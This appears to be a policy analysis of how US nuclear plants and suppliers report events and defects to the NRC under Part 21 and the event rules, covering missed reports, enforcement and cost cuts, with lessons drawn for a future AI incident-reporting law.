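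Curtiss-Wright finished its evaluation on 6 May, day 119, and reported in *Interim 10 CFR Part 21 Report QDC's* (2025) that it had found no reportable defect. The whole batch had gone to Rosemount, which had scrapped the questionable connectors and supplied none to a power plant. If Curtiss-Wright had found a defect that day, the written report could have come as late as day 156. The NRC would still have known about the problem since day 59, which is the main benefit of an interim report.

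#### Before day zero

The deadline for an operator's event report generally runs from when somebody first sees the problem, but a supplier's deadline under Part 21 runs from when its staff finish writing the problem up. Part 21 sets no limit on the time between the first sign of trouble and that document, so staff may first spend weeks waiting for a returned part or deciding whether the contract covers the fault.

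This definition probably helps the NRC because an inspector can check the date on a document, while people may disagree about when a technician first noticed something odd. It also spares firms from starting an evaluation every time a customer complains. But it gives more time to firms that are slow to write things down, and an AI developer under the same definition could delay its deadline by putting off writing a memo.

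ASCO (2025) wrote to the NRC on 24 April 2025 about solenoid valves that failed to move fully after long periods without power. The letter's first reference is ASCO's own evaluation of a returned part, dated 5 January 2024, more than 15 months earlier. The gap shows how much time can pass between a supplier's first look at a failed part and its letter to the NRC. It does not prove that ASCO broke the rule, because the evaluation may not have identified a deviation that could matter for safety.

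### Duties between suppliers and their customers

A supplier often knows how its part can fail but not what the part does in each plant. If it discovers a deviation and determines that it cannot evaluate the effect on safety, it must inform its purchasers or the affected licensees within five working days of that determination so that they can evaluate it. The 60 days allowed for evaluation may then start again. For example, a supplier could determine on day 60 that it cannot do the evaluation and tell a plant on day 67. If the plant completes its own document the same day and then uses all the time allowed, its written report will be due on about day 164.

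Rosemount Nuclear Instruments faced this difficulty later in 2025 with some of its own pressure transmitters, which send readings from the plant to its control systems. Certain resistors inside them were corroding, which made the signal drop off the bottom of its scale. In its *Notification under 10 CFR Part 21 for Rosemount Model 3154 Pressure Transmitters* (2025), the company wrote that it lacked complete information on how plants used the transmitters and could not determine the effect on their operation. It asked users to review each application themselves and attached a list of 43 US sites, counting Salem and Hope Creek as one.

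Fewer than 0.65 percent of the transmitters had failed in this way, and 70 percent of the failures were at two reactor sites. Staff at most of the other sites would have had little reason to suspect a problem from their own records. Rosemount could see the problem because all its customers sent failed units back to the factory.

A supplier can write such a list only if it knows where its products went. Part 21 therefore requires suppliers of basic components to keep a record of purchasers for ten years after delivery. Firms that provide certified or approved reactor designs must keep theirs for 15 years. These records may still not show where a part ended up if it passed through several companies. The NRC's *Interim Part 21 Report* on motors that ABB had supplied through another firm, Flowserve, lists the affected plants as unknown. ABB had also not received the failed motor for inspection.

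Purchase contracts for basic components must state that Part 21 applies, so a seller can't easily claim later that it thought it was selling an ordinary part. The seller must put the same clause in its own contracts for basic components, which extends the Part 21 duties down the supply chain.

Firms must also keep their evaluations of all deviations for five years, including those they judged harmless. Inspectors can therefore check decisions not to report, which would otherwise leave no trace outside the firm. In one reporting period, NRC staff carried out 13 vendor inspections that covered Part 21 and the quality assurance rules. An AI regulator would probably want the same access to evaluations that a developer had decided not to report.

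### Ordinary parts in safety systems

Plants buy some of their safety equipment from manufacturers that don't specialize in nuclear parts. Under a process called dedication, a company can qualify a commercial-grade part, one not designed and made as a basic component, for safety use. The company identifies the part's "critical characteristics", the properties it needs to do its safety job, and verifies them through inspections, tests or analysis. It may also survey the manufacturer's controls or study the part's past performance. If these properties can be verified only by inspections during manufacture, the part does not qualify as commercial grade.

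The original manufacturer is exempt from Part 21 for the commercial-grade parts it sells. The company that dedicates the part must evaluate deviations, report defects and keep records that the NRC can audit. That company may be the plant operator, the manufacturer itself or a third party.

Dedication can miss defects because the dedicator checks only the properties it thought of. Curtiss-Wright dedicated a set of NAMCO limit switches and shipped them to the utility Xcel Energy in February 2025. When Xcel tested them by having the switch arm return slowly to the centre, two failed because their contacts changed over too early. Curtiss-Wright's *Final Part 21 notification report on CW supplied Namco Limit Switches* (2025) traces the fault to an undersized part inside the switch. Curtiss-Wright promised to add the slow-return test to its dedication plans, and NAMCO now runs it on all its limit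 switches.

Xcel reported the failures to Curtiss-Wright on 21 May, and Curtiss-Wright received the switches on 29 May. It sent the NRC its first report on 25 July and its final one on 20 November. The first report came 65 days after the complaint and 57 days after the switches arrived. The supplier gave no discovery date in its final report. It spent much of the time after July waiting for NAMCO, which had to examine a switch before anyone understood the cause. Curtiss-Wright had sold switches from the affected batch only to Xcel. NAMCO might have had other buyers, but Part 21 would not have required it to warn them about switches it sold as commercial-grade parts.

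Several motor-driven actuators at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee jammed because particles had formed in their lubricating oil. The actuators open and close dampers that ventilate the emergency diesel generator rooms, and a generator could overheat if its dampers failed to open. Paragon Energy Solutions' *Defect with Schneider Electric Actuator Part Number MA-418-0-0-4* (2026) describes the supplier's investigation. Paragon, which had dedicated the actuators, learned from the oil company that the oil had a shelf life of five years. Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, had never included a shelf life in its equipment literature and published one only when Paragon asked.

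Paragon limited its defect report to 18 actuators that it had supplied to Watts Bar, all from a 2017 manufacturing run. It did so because it had found no similar failures in industry records going back to 1994, and no oil breakdown in two actuators made in 2016 and 2018. Two is a small sample, but the industry records make the conclusion more plausible. Paragon gave 26 January as the date it obtained the information. It notified the NRC on 28 January, at the end of the two days allowed, and sent the written report on 25 February, at the end of the 30 days allowed.

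### Liability and confidential reports

An officer may authorise someone else to send the report but remains personally responsible for it. This personal duty seems to involve fairly senior people. A vice-president signed the Paragon report, and at Rosemount the vice-president and general manager signed the notice and took responsibility for any further action at the factory.

A director or officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty, unless the agency's broader rules on deliberate misconduct already cover the firm. The NRC can fine licensees for failing to report, whether or not the failure was intentional, and can take enforcement action against a dedicator that fails to evaluate a deviation or keep records. Willfully violating the rules, or attempting or conspiring to do so, can also lead to criminal penalties.

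If the penalty covered only knowing failures to report, officers would have a reason to avoid learning about defects. The duty to inform them within five working days of an evaluation makes that harder. But this duty does not apply to suspicions, and under the longest timetable an officer could know nothing until day 67 without anyone breaking the rule.

Employees, like anyone else, may report a known or suspected defect directly to the NRC without waiting for an officer to do so. The NRC will keep the person's identity confidential as far as the law allows. Manufacturers of commercial-grade parts may also report defects, though they have no duty to. The NRC accepts collect calls, and its headquarters line is open day and night. Firms must post Part 21, the 1974 law behind it, and their own procedures where staff can see them. If posting the rule and procedures isn't practicable, firms may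 instead post a notice that lists where to find them and whom to tell about a problem.

These arrangements cost little and let the NRC hear about a problem before a firm has written it down. They still rely on an employee recognising the problem and being willing to call.

### The Quad Cities batteries, 2025

*Scram Due to 125 VDC Voltage Fluctuations from Battery Cell Failure* (Quad Cities Nuclear Power Station, 2025) is a written event report from a two-reactor plant in Illinois. On 19 May 2025, a failing battery cell made the voltage fluctuate on an electrical circuit at the plant, and Unit 1 tripped. The cell's positive terminal post had separated. Workers replaced the cell and began testing the battery, but a neighbouring cell's post then separated and started a small fire. A third cell failed while they were replacing the whole set. The NRC (2025) had launched a special inspection by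 3 June.

Paragon Energy Solutions had supplied the battery, which Stryten made. Paragon sent engineers to Quad Cities immediately and started a failure analysis soon after it received the failed cells. In September, a battery post separated at a second plant, Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. Paragon then reported the problem in *Potential Deviation related to Stryten (formally GNB) N&M Series Flooded Batteries* (2025).

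| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Battery failure trips Quad Cities Unit 1 | 0 |
| 18 July | Quad Cities submits its written event report | 60 |
| September | A post separates at Calvert Cliffs | 105 to 134 |
| 9 October | Paragon's "date of discovery" | 143 |
| 11 October | Paragon notifies the NRC and lists affected plants | 145 |
| 31 October | Paragon sends an interim report | 165 |
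| 15 December | Paragon sends its final report | 210 |

Paragon acted quickly after its own date of discovery. It decided that day that the matter was reportable and notified the NRC two days later "out of an abundance of caution", before it had identified a specific defect. But this first notice came almost five months after the trip. If the 60 days had started on 19 May, Paragon would have had to send the NRC at least an interim report by 18 July, 85 days before its actual notice and before the failure at Calvert Cliffs.

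Paragon had some reason to wait. A battery at one plant may fail because of something local, such as a hot room or badly supported cables, but the second failure made a common cause much more likely. This kind of failure was also unfamiliar. In a March letter, the NRC (2026) cited the industry's lack of experience with separated battery posts as one reason for treating a violation less severely. It is hard to know whether an earlier warning would have prevented the failure at Calvert Cliffs, since Paragon might not yet have known what to tell the staff there to look for.

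Even in October, Paragon Energy Solutions gave plants limited advice. It told them that the corroded area was not visible during routine inspection and recommended checking cells with unusually high voltage. Twenty days later, its interim report, *Potential Deviation Related to Stryten (formally GNB) N&M Series Flooded Batteries* (2025), stated that advanced corrosion was often visible and asked plants to inspect their batteries, with photographs of cracks, bulges and blackened posts attached. Plants with new batteries could ask Paragon to examine the seals before installation. The October notice alerted plants to the danger, but they needed the interim report to search for it properly.

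The first notice named 21 US plants with the affected types of battery, as well as customers in Canada and South Korea. It left out the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which Paragon added in the interim report, bringing the US total to 22. The list covered sales since 2005, although Part 21 allowed Paragon to discard purchaser records ten years after each delivery. The cells that failed had been in service for 14 years at Quad Cities and 11 at Calvert Cliffs. A supplier that kept records only as long as the rule required might have been unable to trace its oldest batteries, which slow corrosion had the most time to damage.

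## Too few reports: how reportable events and defects were missed

The NRC waited almost five months for the supplier's first notice about the Quad Cities batteries. It never received notices about some other defective parts. Most of what is known about these missing reports comes from the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, which works independently of the agency's staff. The office audited defect reporting in 2011 and investigated counterfeit parts in 2022.

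### The 2011 audit

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011) examined whether the operators of the country's 104 reactors were reporting defects in installed equipment, as section 206 of the 1974 Act requires. Between July and December 2010, the auditors interviewed NRC managers, inspectors and licensee officials. They also reviewed LERs and Part 21 reports from June 2009 to June 2010.

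NRC staff had already begun their own search after inspectors found possible unreported defects at one plant in mid-2009. Among LERs from December 2009 to September 2010, the staff found 24 that pointed to a Part 21 defect the licensee had not reported under that rule. The auditors found 11 such LERs in the period they reviewed and asked the staff to check them. The staff agreed about five, and either disagreed about the other six or could not tell from the LER. Even specialists evidently struggle to tell from an event report whether a defective part caused the event.

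In all these cases the licensee had at least filed an event report. To see what licensees had not reported at all, the auditors read control room logs from three reactors for the last quarter of 2009. They concluded that for every safety-related component failure that licensees reported, several more fell below the threshold for an event report. Many of the failed parts may have worn out, and the auditors did not say how many were defective.

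The interviews are more telling because they concern what companies did as a matter of policy, so the finding doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a particular failure. Four of seven senior resident inspectors described licensees that checked whether a defective part had caused a reportable event and went no further if it had not. The auditors determined that licensees with at least 28 percent of the country's reactors, or about 29 reactors, followed this as standard practice and did not notify the NRC of a defect unless the event rules required a report.

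### A gap between the event rules and the defect rule

The licensees had a basis for this practice. The NRC revised Part 21 in 1991, partly so that operators would not have to report the same problem twice. Under § 21.2(c), an operator meets its Part 21 duty through "evaluation of potential defects and appropriate reporting of defects" under § 50.72 or § 50.73. It is unclear whether Part 21 still applies if the operator evaluates a potential defect and concludes that those sections require no report.

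In the notice accompanying the 1991 change, the NRC wrote that in such a case "the obligations of part 21 are met by the evaluation." It went further in the October 2000 edition of its event-reporting handbook, stating that the only defects at an operating reactor that might be reportable under Part 21 alone were those in parts still on the shelf.

Suppose a plant has two cooling-water pumps, either of which can do the whole job. The shaft of one pump breaks because its manufacturer used the wrong steel. The operator evaluates the failure under the event rules, which exempt it as a single failure because the second pump was working. The operator therefore files no report, replaces the shaft and considers its Part 21 duty met. Part 21 is meant to catch the risk that other pumps have the same defect. The second pump may have a shaft from the same batch, and so may both pumps at another plant,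 where they could fail together.

The event rules cover conditions that "could have prevented" a safety function as well as actual losses of one, so they differ less from Part 21 than the auditors suggested. The auditors described the event rules as covering only actual losses and Part 21 as covering possible ones too, though they noted the "could have prevented" wording in a footnote. The exemption for single failures probably accounts for more of the missing reports than this difference does.

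The supplier might not hear about the broken shaft either. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Basis to Clarify 10 CFR Part 21* (2012) notes that a licensee has to evaluate a deviation only for its own use of the part. If the deviation is harmless in that use, the licensee need not tell the supplier, even though another plant may use the same part for a more critical job. NRC staff considered requiring customers to tell their suppliers about deviations, but decided that this would probably add burden for little gain in safety and preferred to encourage it as good practice. That judgement seems doubtful, because a short message to the supplier would be far less work than a report to the NRC.

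An AI law could easily reproduce the gap in § 21.2(c). Suppose a developer must report both safety incidents and capability jumps, and the law treats an evaluation under the incident rule as satisfying both duties. The developer could evaluate a jump, find that it had caused no incident, and lawfully leave it unreported. A drafter could prevent this by lifting the duty to report jumps only when the regulator has already received a report on the same facts. Part 21 contains such a clause, which excuses an officer who knows that the NRC has been notified in writing. But some fuel facilities relied on event reports that didn't identify the supplier, so the NRC staff considered requiring the earlier report to mention Part 21 and include all the information Part 21 requires.

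### The replies, and a rule the NRC abandoned

NRC managers told the auditors that the audit report would help clarify the rules, and made no formal comments. In a September 2011 note to the commissioners' assistants, the agency's staff said that an operator has met its Part 21 duty if its evaluation under the event rules leads to a report. If no report results, the operator must make sure the evaluation also satisfies Part 21. According to the draft regulatory basis, the staff had always intended the 1991 change to mean this.

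The NRC planned to put this into the rule itself and expected to finish by December 2014 (Dingbaum, 2012, *Status of Recommendations*). In the meantime, it removed the discussion of Part 21 from its draft of the new handbook. It also had to decide how inspectors should check for unreported defects. It already had a procedure for inspecting Part 21 programmes, but senior resident inspectors had told the auditors that nothing in their baseline programme, the minimum inspection every plant receives, prompted them to use it. The staff declined to add the procedure to that programme because it did not rank issues by risk. Instead, they promised to have inspectors check, in their daily review of problems at a plant, whether any problem needed a Part 21 evaluation.

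The industry did not want a new rule. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association whose members include all the licensed operators of US commercial plants, wrote its own guidance and asked the NRC to endorse it. In *Submittal of NEI 14-09, Guidelines for Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21*, Earls (2014) argued on the institute's behalf that guidance could resolve every issue the NRC had identified and avoid "an unnecessary Part 21 rulemaking." Under the guidance, an operator should state in an LER that Part 21 applies and include as much of the Part 21 information as possible, according to the summary in *Industry Guidance on Part 21 Evaluation and Reporting* (NRC Workshop on Vendor Oversight, 2016). That would make defects easier to spot in LERs like the 24 that NRC staff had found, but it would not help when a defect leads to no LER.

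In April 2016 the Commission ended the rulemaking as part of a cost-cutting review. Two years later the NRC endorsed the industry's document in a voluntary guide, *Evaluating Deviations and Reporting Defects and Noncompliance under 10 CFR Part 21* (2018). In it, the NRC conceded that its earlier attempts at guidance had not reduced the number of inspection findings about Part 21. Baker (2018), in *Status of Recommendations*, nevertheless accepted the guide for the Inspector General's office as meeting the original intent of the office's recommendation to revise the rule, and closed the audit. As of June 2026, the eCFR's *Part 21—Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* still had the disputed wording in § 21.2(c).

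### Counterfeit parts, 2022

Several people had told the NRC's Office of the Inspector General that most or all US plants contained counterfeit parts and that the NRC was ignoring the problem. The office's *Special Inquiry into Counterfeit, Fraudulent, and Suspect Items* (2022) sampled one plant in each of the NRC's four regions. At one plant, nine entries in the licensee's records of problems and repairs were coded as involving counterfeit or fraudulent items, and three of the nine confirmed that such items had been in use. The other three licensees did not track counterfeits in these records, so the lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that their plants had none.

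An unnamed NRC employee told the investigators about an emergency cooling-water pump at another plant. Its shaft had snapped very soon after it entered service, and the licensee's own investigation confirmed that the material was counterfeit. The licensee did not report this to the NRC. Its compliance manager held that Part 21 covered a counterfeit part only if somebody found it before installation, much as the 2000 handbook had suggested.

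When the employee raised the case with NRC specialists, they told him that the agency's lawyers had recently interpreted the rules to mean that an operator that had evaluated a failure under 50.73 did not need to report it under Part 21, even if the evaluation led to no report. The specialists shared his concern but told him to stop pursuing the violation, and said that a new rule would restore the original purpose of Part 21. Their mention of a new rule suggests that the conversation took place before the Commission ended the rulemaking in 2016. If it took place after September 2011, the interpretation they applied contradicted the position that NRC staff had given the commissioners' assistants.

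At a different plant, about 15 temperature sensors suddenly began to fail much more often. They monitored areas such as the steam line tunnel, where a rise in temperature could reveal a broken steam pipe. There was evidence that some had been repaired with defective parts. The licensee screened the failures under 50.73 and reported none, because they had not disabled a whole safety function, caused an emergency shutdown or kept equipment out of service for too long. It claimed that this made a Part 21 evaluation unnecessary. The NRC issued a "green" finding, its least serious grade, for poor maintenance.

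Both accounts come largely from one person, but they match what inspectors and licensees had described in 2011. A source at one licensee also told the investigators that two or three parts a year met the criteria for Part 21 screening, but the investigators found no Part 21 report from that licensee in the NRC's records.

#### How many counterfeits there are

Industry bodies had reported fewer than ten possible counterfeit cases since 2016. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight of Counterfeit, Fraudulent, and Suspect* (2022), published on the same day as the inquiry, said that the true number could be higher but that the auditors lacked the data for a valid estimate. The Department of Energy, which requires its own nuclear facilities to report counterfeits, recorded five counterfeit safety components in fiscal year 2021. Its laboratory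 staff estimated that they had left more than 100 other counterfeit components unreported. These figures don't transfer to commercial power plants, but they suggest that the count depends heavily on whether anyone has a duty to look for counterfeits and report them.

The NRC did not always pass on the reports it received. The auditors interviewed 37 staff, and 13 had not heard about possible counterfeit circuit breakers at plants in the north-eastern region. A Florida utility found counterfeit breakers in February 2021, and the manufacturer later confirmed that somebody was illegally producing breakers under its name. The NRC sent a notice to the international community that August, but a year after the discovery it still had not published one of its own information notices about the breakers.

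In *Response to the Office of the Inspector General's Special Inquiry*, Dorman (2022) replied for the NRC that its staff had found no evidence of counterfeits threatening reactor safety. The staff judged the added risk small because plants have several layers of protection, and planned only incremental improvements. The layers of protection are a good reason to doubt that one bad part would cause an accident, but the lack of evidence is a weaker one because the staff drew partly on records of operating experience, which would often lack unreported defects.

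#### Ten years of complaints from one person

One person who complained about counterfeits had been writing to the NRC, phoning it and speaking up at its meetings for ten years, mostly about the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency had sent this person 18 letters since 2014 but never brought the concerns before the board that reviews allegations. The NRC had asked for more specific information and apparently did not get it. In a 2014 letter, it assured the person that Seabrook's owner had a system to identify and correct counterfeit equipment. The Inspector General's investigators later learned that the owner did not track counterfeits in that system.

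An agency cannot investigate every vague complaint, and the NRC's investigators had substantiated none of the 12 allegations about counterfeits they had looked into since 2010. Still, complaints from outside led to the 2022 inquiry, which turned up the cases of the pump shaft and the temperature instruments.

### Penalties for late and missing reports

The 2011 auditors found that the NRC had not fined a plant operator or taken other significant enforcement action over a Part 21 reporting lapse in at least eight years. Its inspectors had found possible violations, including one that had been pending for two years, but the agency chose not to cite them until it had resolved its contradictory guidance. Lochbaum (2011) called these "serious gaps in enforcement" in *Inspector General Faults NRC for Not Enforcing Safety Regulations*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

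Penalties for reporting failures still seem to be uncommon. The NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026) had one entry by 11 March, and it concerned the maintenance of a pump. In the cases that the NRC has pursued, the late or faulty report is usually one part of a larger problem:

- Heavy rain in January 2014 sent about 50,000 gallons of water into a building at the St. Lucie plant in Florida, through conduits with degraded flood protection. The NRC cited the owner for incomplete and inaccurate information in two submissions. One was a written event report on the safety significance of the degraded and missing seals. It rated the violation at Severity Level III, the second lowest of four grades, and issued a notice of violation.
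- A technician at Terracon Consultants, an engineering firm, deliberately failed to secure a portable gauge containing radioactive material, which fell off a vehicle and lay in a public place for a few hours. Terracon did not notify the NRC immediately after discovering the loss. The NRC set a penalty of $45,000 for five violations.
- The NRC found an apparent case of wilfully falsified calibration certificates for test equipment used at nuclear plants. It settled the case through mediation and a binding order, without a citation or a fine.
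- At the Watts Bar plant, the NRC alleged, operators did not make log entries that accurately depicted a loss of control over the water level in part of the reactor's cooling system. It also alleged that somebody had given its investigators incomplete or inaccurate information in an interview. The agency was still reviewing the reply from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which owns the plant, when it published this account.

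The NRC also ordered the Tennessee Valley Authority to pay $606,942, more than 13 times the Terracon penalty, for breaking the rule that protects employees who raise safety concerns. The difference makes some sense if the agency depends on employees to tell it about problems that their company hasn't reported.

### Why the reports did not arrive

The failures have five main causes, though some cases fit more than one.

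| Cause | Example | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| The clock had not started | The supplier of the Quad Cities batteries dated its discovery 143 days after the first failure | The same kind of failure at another plant |
| The operator judged the event insignificant | The temperature instruments kept failing, but the operator found nothing serious enough for an event report | An NRC employee told investigators |
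| Two rules left a gap | The operator evaluated the counterfeit pump shaft under the event rules and reported it under neither rule | The shaft snapped, and an NRC employee pursued the case |
| Staff did not know the duty | A licensee believed that Part 21 applied only after the loss of a safety function | Resident inspectors told auditors |
| Somebody concealed the facts | Operators at Watts Bar allegedly left accurate entries out of the log | An NRC investigation |

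Some inspectors shared the licensees' misunderstanding. One resident inspector told the 2011 auditors that an evaluation under the event rules was enough, and another said that Part 21 was more the supplier's responsibility than the operator's. The NRC had a 1977 set of questions and answers that its staff still considered valid, but newer employees rarely used it, partly because of its age. NRC inspectors also found that some suppliers had e-mailed customers about a departure from the contract without calling it a deviation, so the customers may not have realised that they needed to evaluate it.

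Concealment seems to explain few of the known cases. The most famous one, the corrosion found in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002, concerned false statements to the NRC more than a missed deadline. Most of the companies in the two Inspector General reports appear to have thought they were complying, and some described their practice openly to auditors. Heavier penalties for knowing violations would have done little to change their reporting. A clearer rule might have helped, as might inspectors who routinely asked to see the evaluations that had led to no report.

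An AI regulator would lack one of these means of detection. The second battery failure exposed a common fault because two plants had bought similar batteries. Usually only one company has a given unreleased AI model, so nobody else is likely to make the same finding and report it. The regulator would therefore depend more on inspectors, employees willing to speak up, and perhaps outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

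### What nobody has counted

Nobody has a full count of the events and defects that went unreported. The 24 LERs that NRC staff found in 2010 and the 11 that the auditors found can't simply be added together, because the two periods overlap by seven months. The auditors also didn't state how many LERs they had read, so a rate can't be calculated from their results. They read three months of control room logs for three reactors.

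Trends in the number of reports are just as hard to interpret. Part 21 reports from plants fell sharply after 2001, and the 2022 investigators found a further drop of at least half since 2011. Plants may have been buying better parts or reporting fewer of the defective ones. The enforcement record cannot settle this, because it reflects what the NRC chooses to pursue. The NRC said in an enforcement memorandum that it will not cite past or future violations of some of its telephone-reporting criteria, so missed calls under those criteria will no longer appear in the record as violations.

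The known cases are also the ones that left evidence, such as an event report, a broken shaft or a persistent complaint. If a defective part is still working, or an operator quietly replaced it after a brief evaluation, there may be no evidence of the defect outside the plant.

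## Too many reports: what the NRC has cut and what the cuts cost

While licensees were leaving defects unreported, the NRC was also receiving reports it did not need. It has amended its telephone rule three times since 1980, in 1983, 1992 and 2000, and dropped several kinds of event from it. In September 2026 it proposed further changes. Each report takes time for plant staff to make and for officials to read, and officials who read many trivial reports may give less attention to a serious one. But a kind of event can look trivial only because it hasn't led to anything serious yet.

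### The 2000 rule

By the late 1990s, the 1983 rules had undergone only minor changes. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) gives two main aims for revising them. The NRC wanted to stop reports of events with little or no safety significance and to match each deadline to when it needed the information. It therefore added the eight-hour deadline for less urgent calls and extended the deadline for the written report from 30 days to 60.

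Licensees sent 24 of the 27 comment letters on the NRC's 1999 proposal, organisations of utilities sent two and a state agency sent one. No safety group commented, so the NRC argued the details almost entirely with the companies that make the reports. Most of them supported the aims but objected to particular provisions, and two of those disputes are useful to anyone drafting a similar rule.

#### One list of systems or a list for each plant

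The old rule required a report when any "engineered safety feature" activated. Each plant listed its own features in its safety analysis, and the lists had little to do with risk. Several plants left out their emergency diesel generators, which matter a great deal in an accident, and most included minor systems such as fuel building ventilation. The NRC proposed to replace the term with a single list of systems that would apply to every plant.

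Most commenters objected, arguing that plants differ so much in design that a system can be vital at one and unimportant at another, and that using each plant's own list would be clearer and simpler. The NRC replied that it wants to hear about an activation because of what it reveals about the plant. If the pumps that supply backup water to the steam generators start, something has disturbed the plant, such as a fall in the water level, regardless of how the plant classifies the pumps.

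The NRC kept the common list but removed several items after commenters showed they were unclear or carried little risk. It also exempted some valves that routinely closed when staff restarted a water-cleaning system after maintenance. Some plants would have to send more reports, but the NRC expected the total to fall.

The same dispute could arise over AI if each developer has published its own list of dangerous capabilities. A rule that relied on those lists would be easier for developers to follow, but two developers could make the same finding and only one would have to report it, perhaps because its list was more cautious.

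The NRC treated emergency service water, which carries heat from the plant to a river, lake or other body of water, differently from the other items on the list. It stopped requiring a telephone report when the system activates, because activation does not by itself indicate the kind of disturbance that the NRC needs to look into at once. It still required a written report because its staff use those reports to estimate how reliable the equipment is. The NRC considered who would use the information and how soon they would need it, which seems a better method than asking whether an event is important in general.

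#### A criterion that might have caught defective parts

The NRC also wanted to stop requiring reports of conditions outside a plant's design basis, meaning the events the plant was designed to withstand. To ensure that serious cases were still reported, it proposed a new criterion for written reports. An operator would have to report a component whose ability to perform its safety function was "significantly degraded" if the same condition could reasonably be expected to affect similar components in the plant.

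Most commenters strongly objected to this. They argued that the other criteria already covered anything significant, that terms such as "significantly degraded" could be interpreted in very different ways, and that operators would have to screen every failure of a single component. They also expected many more reports of little importance, which was the opposite of what the NRC wanted.

The NRC narrowed the criterion in the final version, which requires a report only if a single cause could have prevented a safety function in at least two trains or channels belonging to different systems. (A train is one complete set of duplicate equipment.) Normal wear and shared weaknesses that follow from the approved design do not count. The NRC said operators would not need to screen all single failures, and it estimated that the new criterion would produce fewer reports than the old one.

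In the earlier example, one of a plant's two cooling-water pumps breaks because the manufacturer used the wrong steel in its shaft. Under the 1999 proposal, the operator would probably have had to report the failure, since the other pump's shaft might well be made of the same steel. The criterion the NRC finally adopted would not apply, because both pumps belong to one system. Other criteria could still require a report if the operator examined the second shaft and found the same fault, but an operator that treats the break as a single random failure may never examine it.

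The NRC issued the rule along with the October 2000 edition of its handbook, in which it told operators that Part 21 might separately require reports only about defective parts still on the shelf. So in the same month, the NRC left defects in installed parts to the event rules and dropped the version of the event criterion best suited to catching them. The rule took effect in 2001, just before the sharp fall in defect reports from plants. The timing suggests that the rule may have contributed, but better parts or the statement in the handbook could also explain the fall.

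The commenters' complaint about the burden was reasonable, because pumps, valves and relays fail often and most failures have nothing to do with a bad batch. But the NRC could have kept the duty to check whether a fault was likely to recur in similar parts, and required a report only if recurrence was likely. Licensees would still have had to do some screening, which they wanted to avoid and which the 2011 auditors later found many of them were not doing.

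### The petition to end non-emergency calls

In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the NRC for a much larger cut, the removal of every non-emergency requirement from 10 CFR 50.72 (Nuclear News, *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements*, 2021). Operators would have had to call about a reactor trip or a seriously degraded safety barrier only if they also declared an emergency. They would still have sent written reports within 60 days.

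The NRC received 16 comments, none from a state agency. Eleven came from the institute and reactor licensees, all supporting the petition. Two private citizens supported part of it in a joint comment, another citizen and a nongovernmental organisation opposed it, and the last two comments were off topic. The only full support therefore came from the industry that would be making fewer calls.

The NRC had also asked how people used the notifications, and two private citizens replied that they did not regularly review them. The notifications may still be valuable, since their main readers are NRC staff, and a member of the public may need one only after something has happened at a nearby plant.

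In November 2020, NRC staff recommended examining the requirements through the normal rulemaking process, rather than granting the petition as it stood or rejecting it. The Commission told them to go ahead in July 2021. The NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) announced the decision the next month. The agency then asked for comments on its reasoning in *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2022).

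The staff eventually drafted a rule that would remove six of the telephone requirements and revise the guidance on two others. It would also let licensees submit some notifications by means other than the NRC's dedicated telephone system. In its draft regulatory analysis, the NRC compared this plan with leaving the rule alone and with two milder changes. One would give licensees more time to call, and the other would replace a telephone requirement with a written report.

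According to the NRC, the draft would remove a reporting requirement if the event is unimportant for safety, if the agency does not need to act on it quickly, or if the agency can track it in other ways. Any one of these conditions is enough, so the NRC could stop requiring calls about an important event if its inspectors would hear of it anyway. This is safer for the NRC than for most regulators because it has resident inspectors at the plants. An AI regulator that copied the test would first have to make sure it had another way to learn of such events.

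### What a telephone call costs

The draft analysis is the best available source on how often operators call and what the calls cost. It uses data from 2000 to 2022 to give a rate for each type of notification. These rates add up to about 3.6 notifications a year per reactor, or about seven for a plant with two reactors. The draft rule would remove about 2.6 of the 3.6, or 71 percent.

Two criteria account for more than a third of the total. An average reactor makes 0.778 calls a year to report a major loss of its ability to assess an emergency or communicate, and 0.527 to report a news release or a notice to another government agency. Together these come to 1.3 calls a year, more than the 1.0 that would remain under the draft rule.

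The rates include notifications that licensees later retracted, so they measure how often operators called the NRC and overstate how often something reportable happened. They can't be used to calculate the share of notifications that licensees retract. That share would be worth knowing because in 2024 the NRC cited the burden of retracted notifications as its reason for starting some reporting clocks later. A high share would strengthen that case. A share near zero would not necessarily be good, since it could mean that operators call only when they are already sure.

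The NRC estimated the following savings and costs over the remaining lives of the plants, in 2023 dollars and without discounting future years:

| Who | Cost of making the change | Later savings or costs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | −$332,000 | $5,107,000 | $4,775,000 |
| Industry | −$309,000 | $3,995,000 | $3,686,000 |
| State and local governments | −$263,000 | −$65,000 | −$328,000 |
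| Total | −$904,000 | $9,037,000 | $8,133,000 |

The $8.1 million total covers 1,431 reactor-years (years of operation added up across all the reactors), so the net saving is about $5,700 per reactor per year. The operator would keep about $2,600 of that, a trivial amount for a company running a nuclear plant.

The same figures give a rough cost for each call. Removing 2.6 calls per reactor per year over 1,431 reactor-years would avoid about 3,700 calls. The later savings come to about $1,100 per call for the industry and $1,400 for the NRC. The industry's total works out to about 8.4 hours of work per call, roughly a tenth of the official estimate for a written report. Since the call is short, most of that time presumably goes to deciding whether the event is reportable and checking the facts.

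A call costs the NRC more than it costs the licensee, so the regulator has more to gain from a cut, even though reporting is usually discussed as a burden on companies. Under an AI rule, the government would have to budget for the same work. Its costs per report would probably be higher at first, because few officials would have experience judging an unfamiliar test result.

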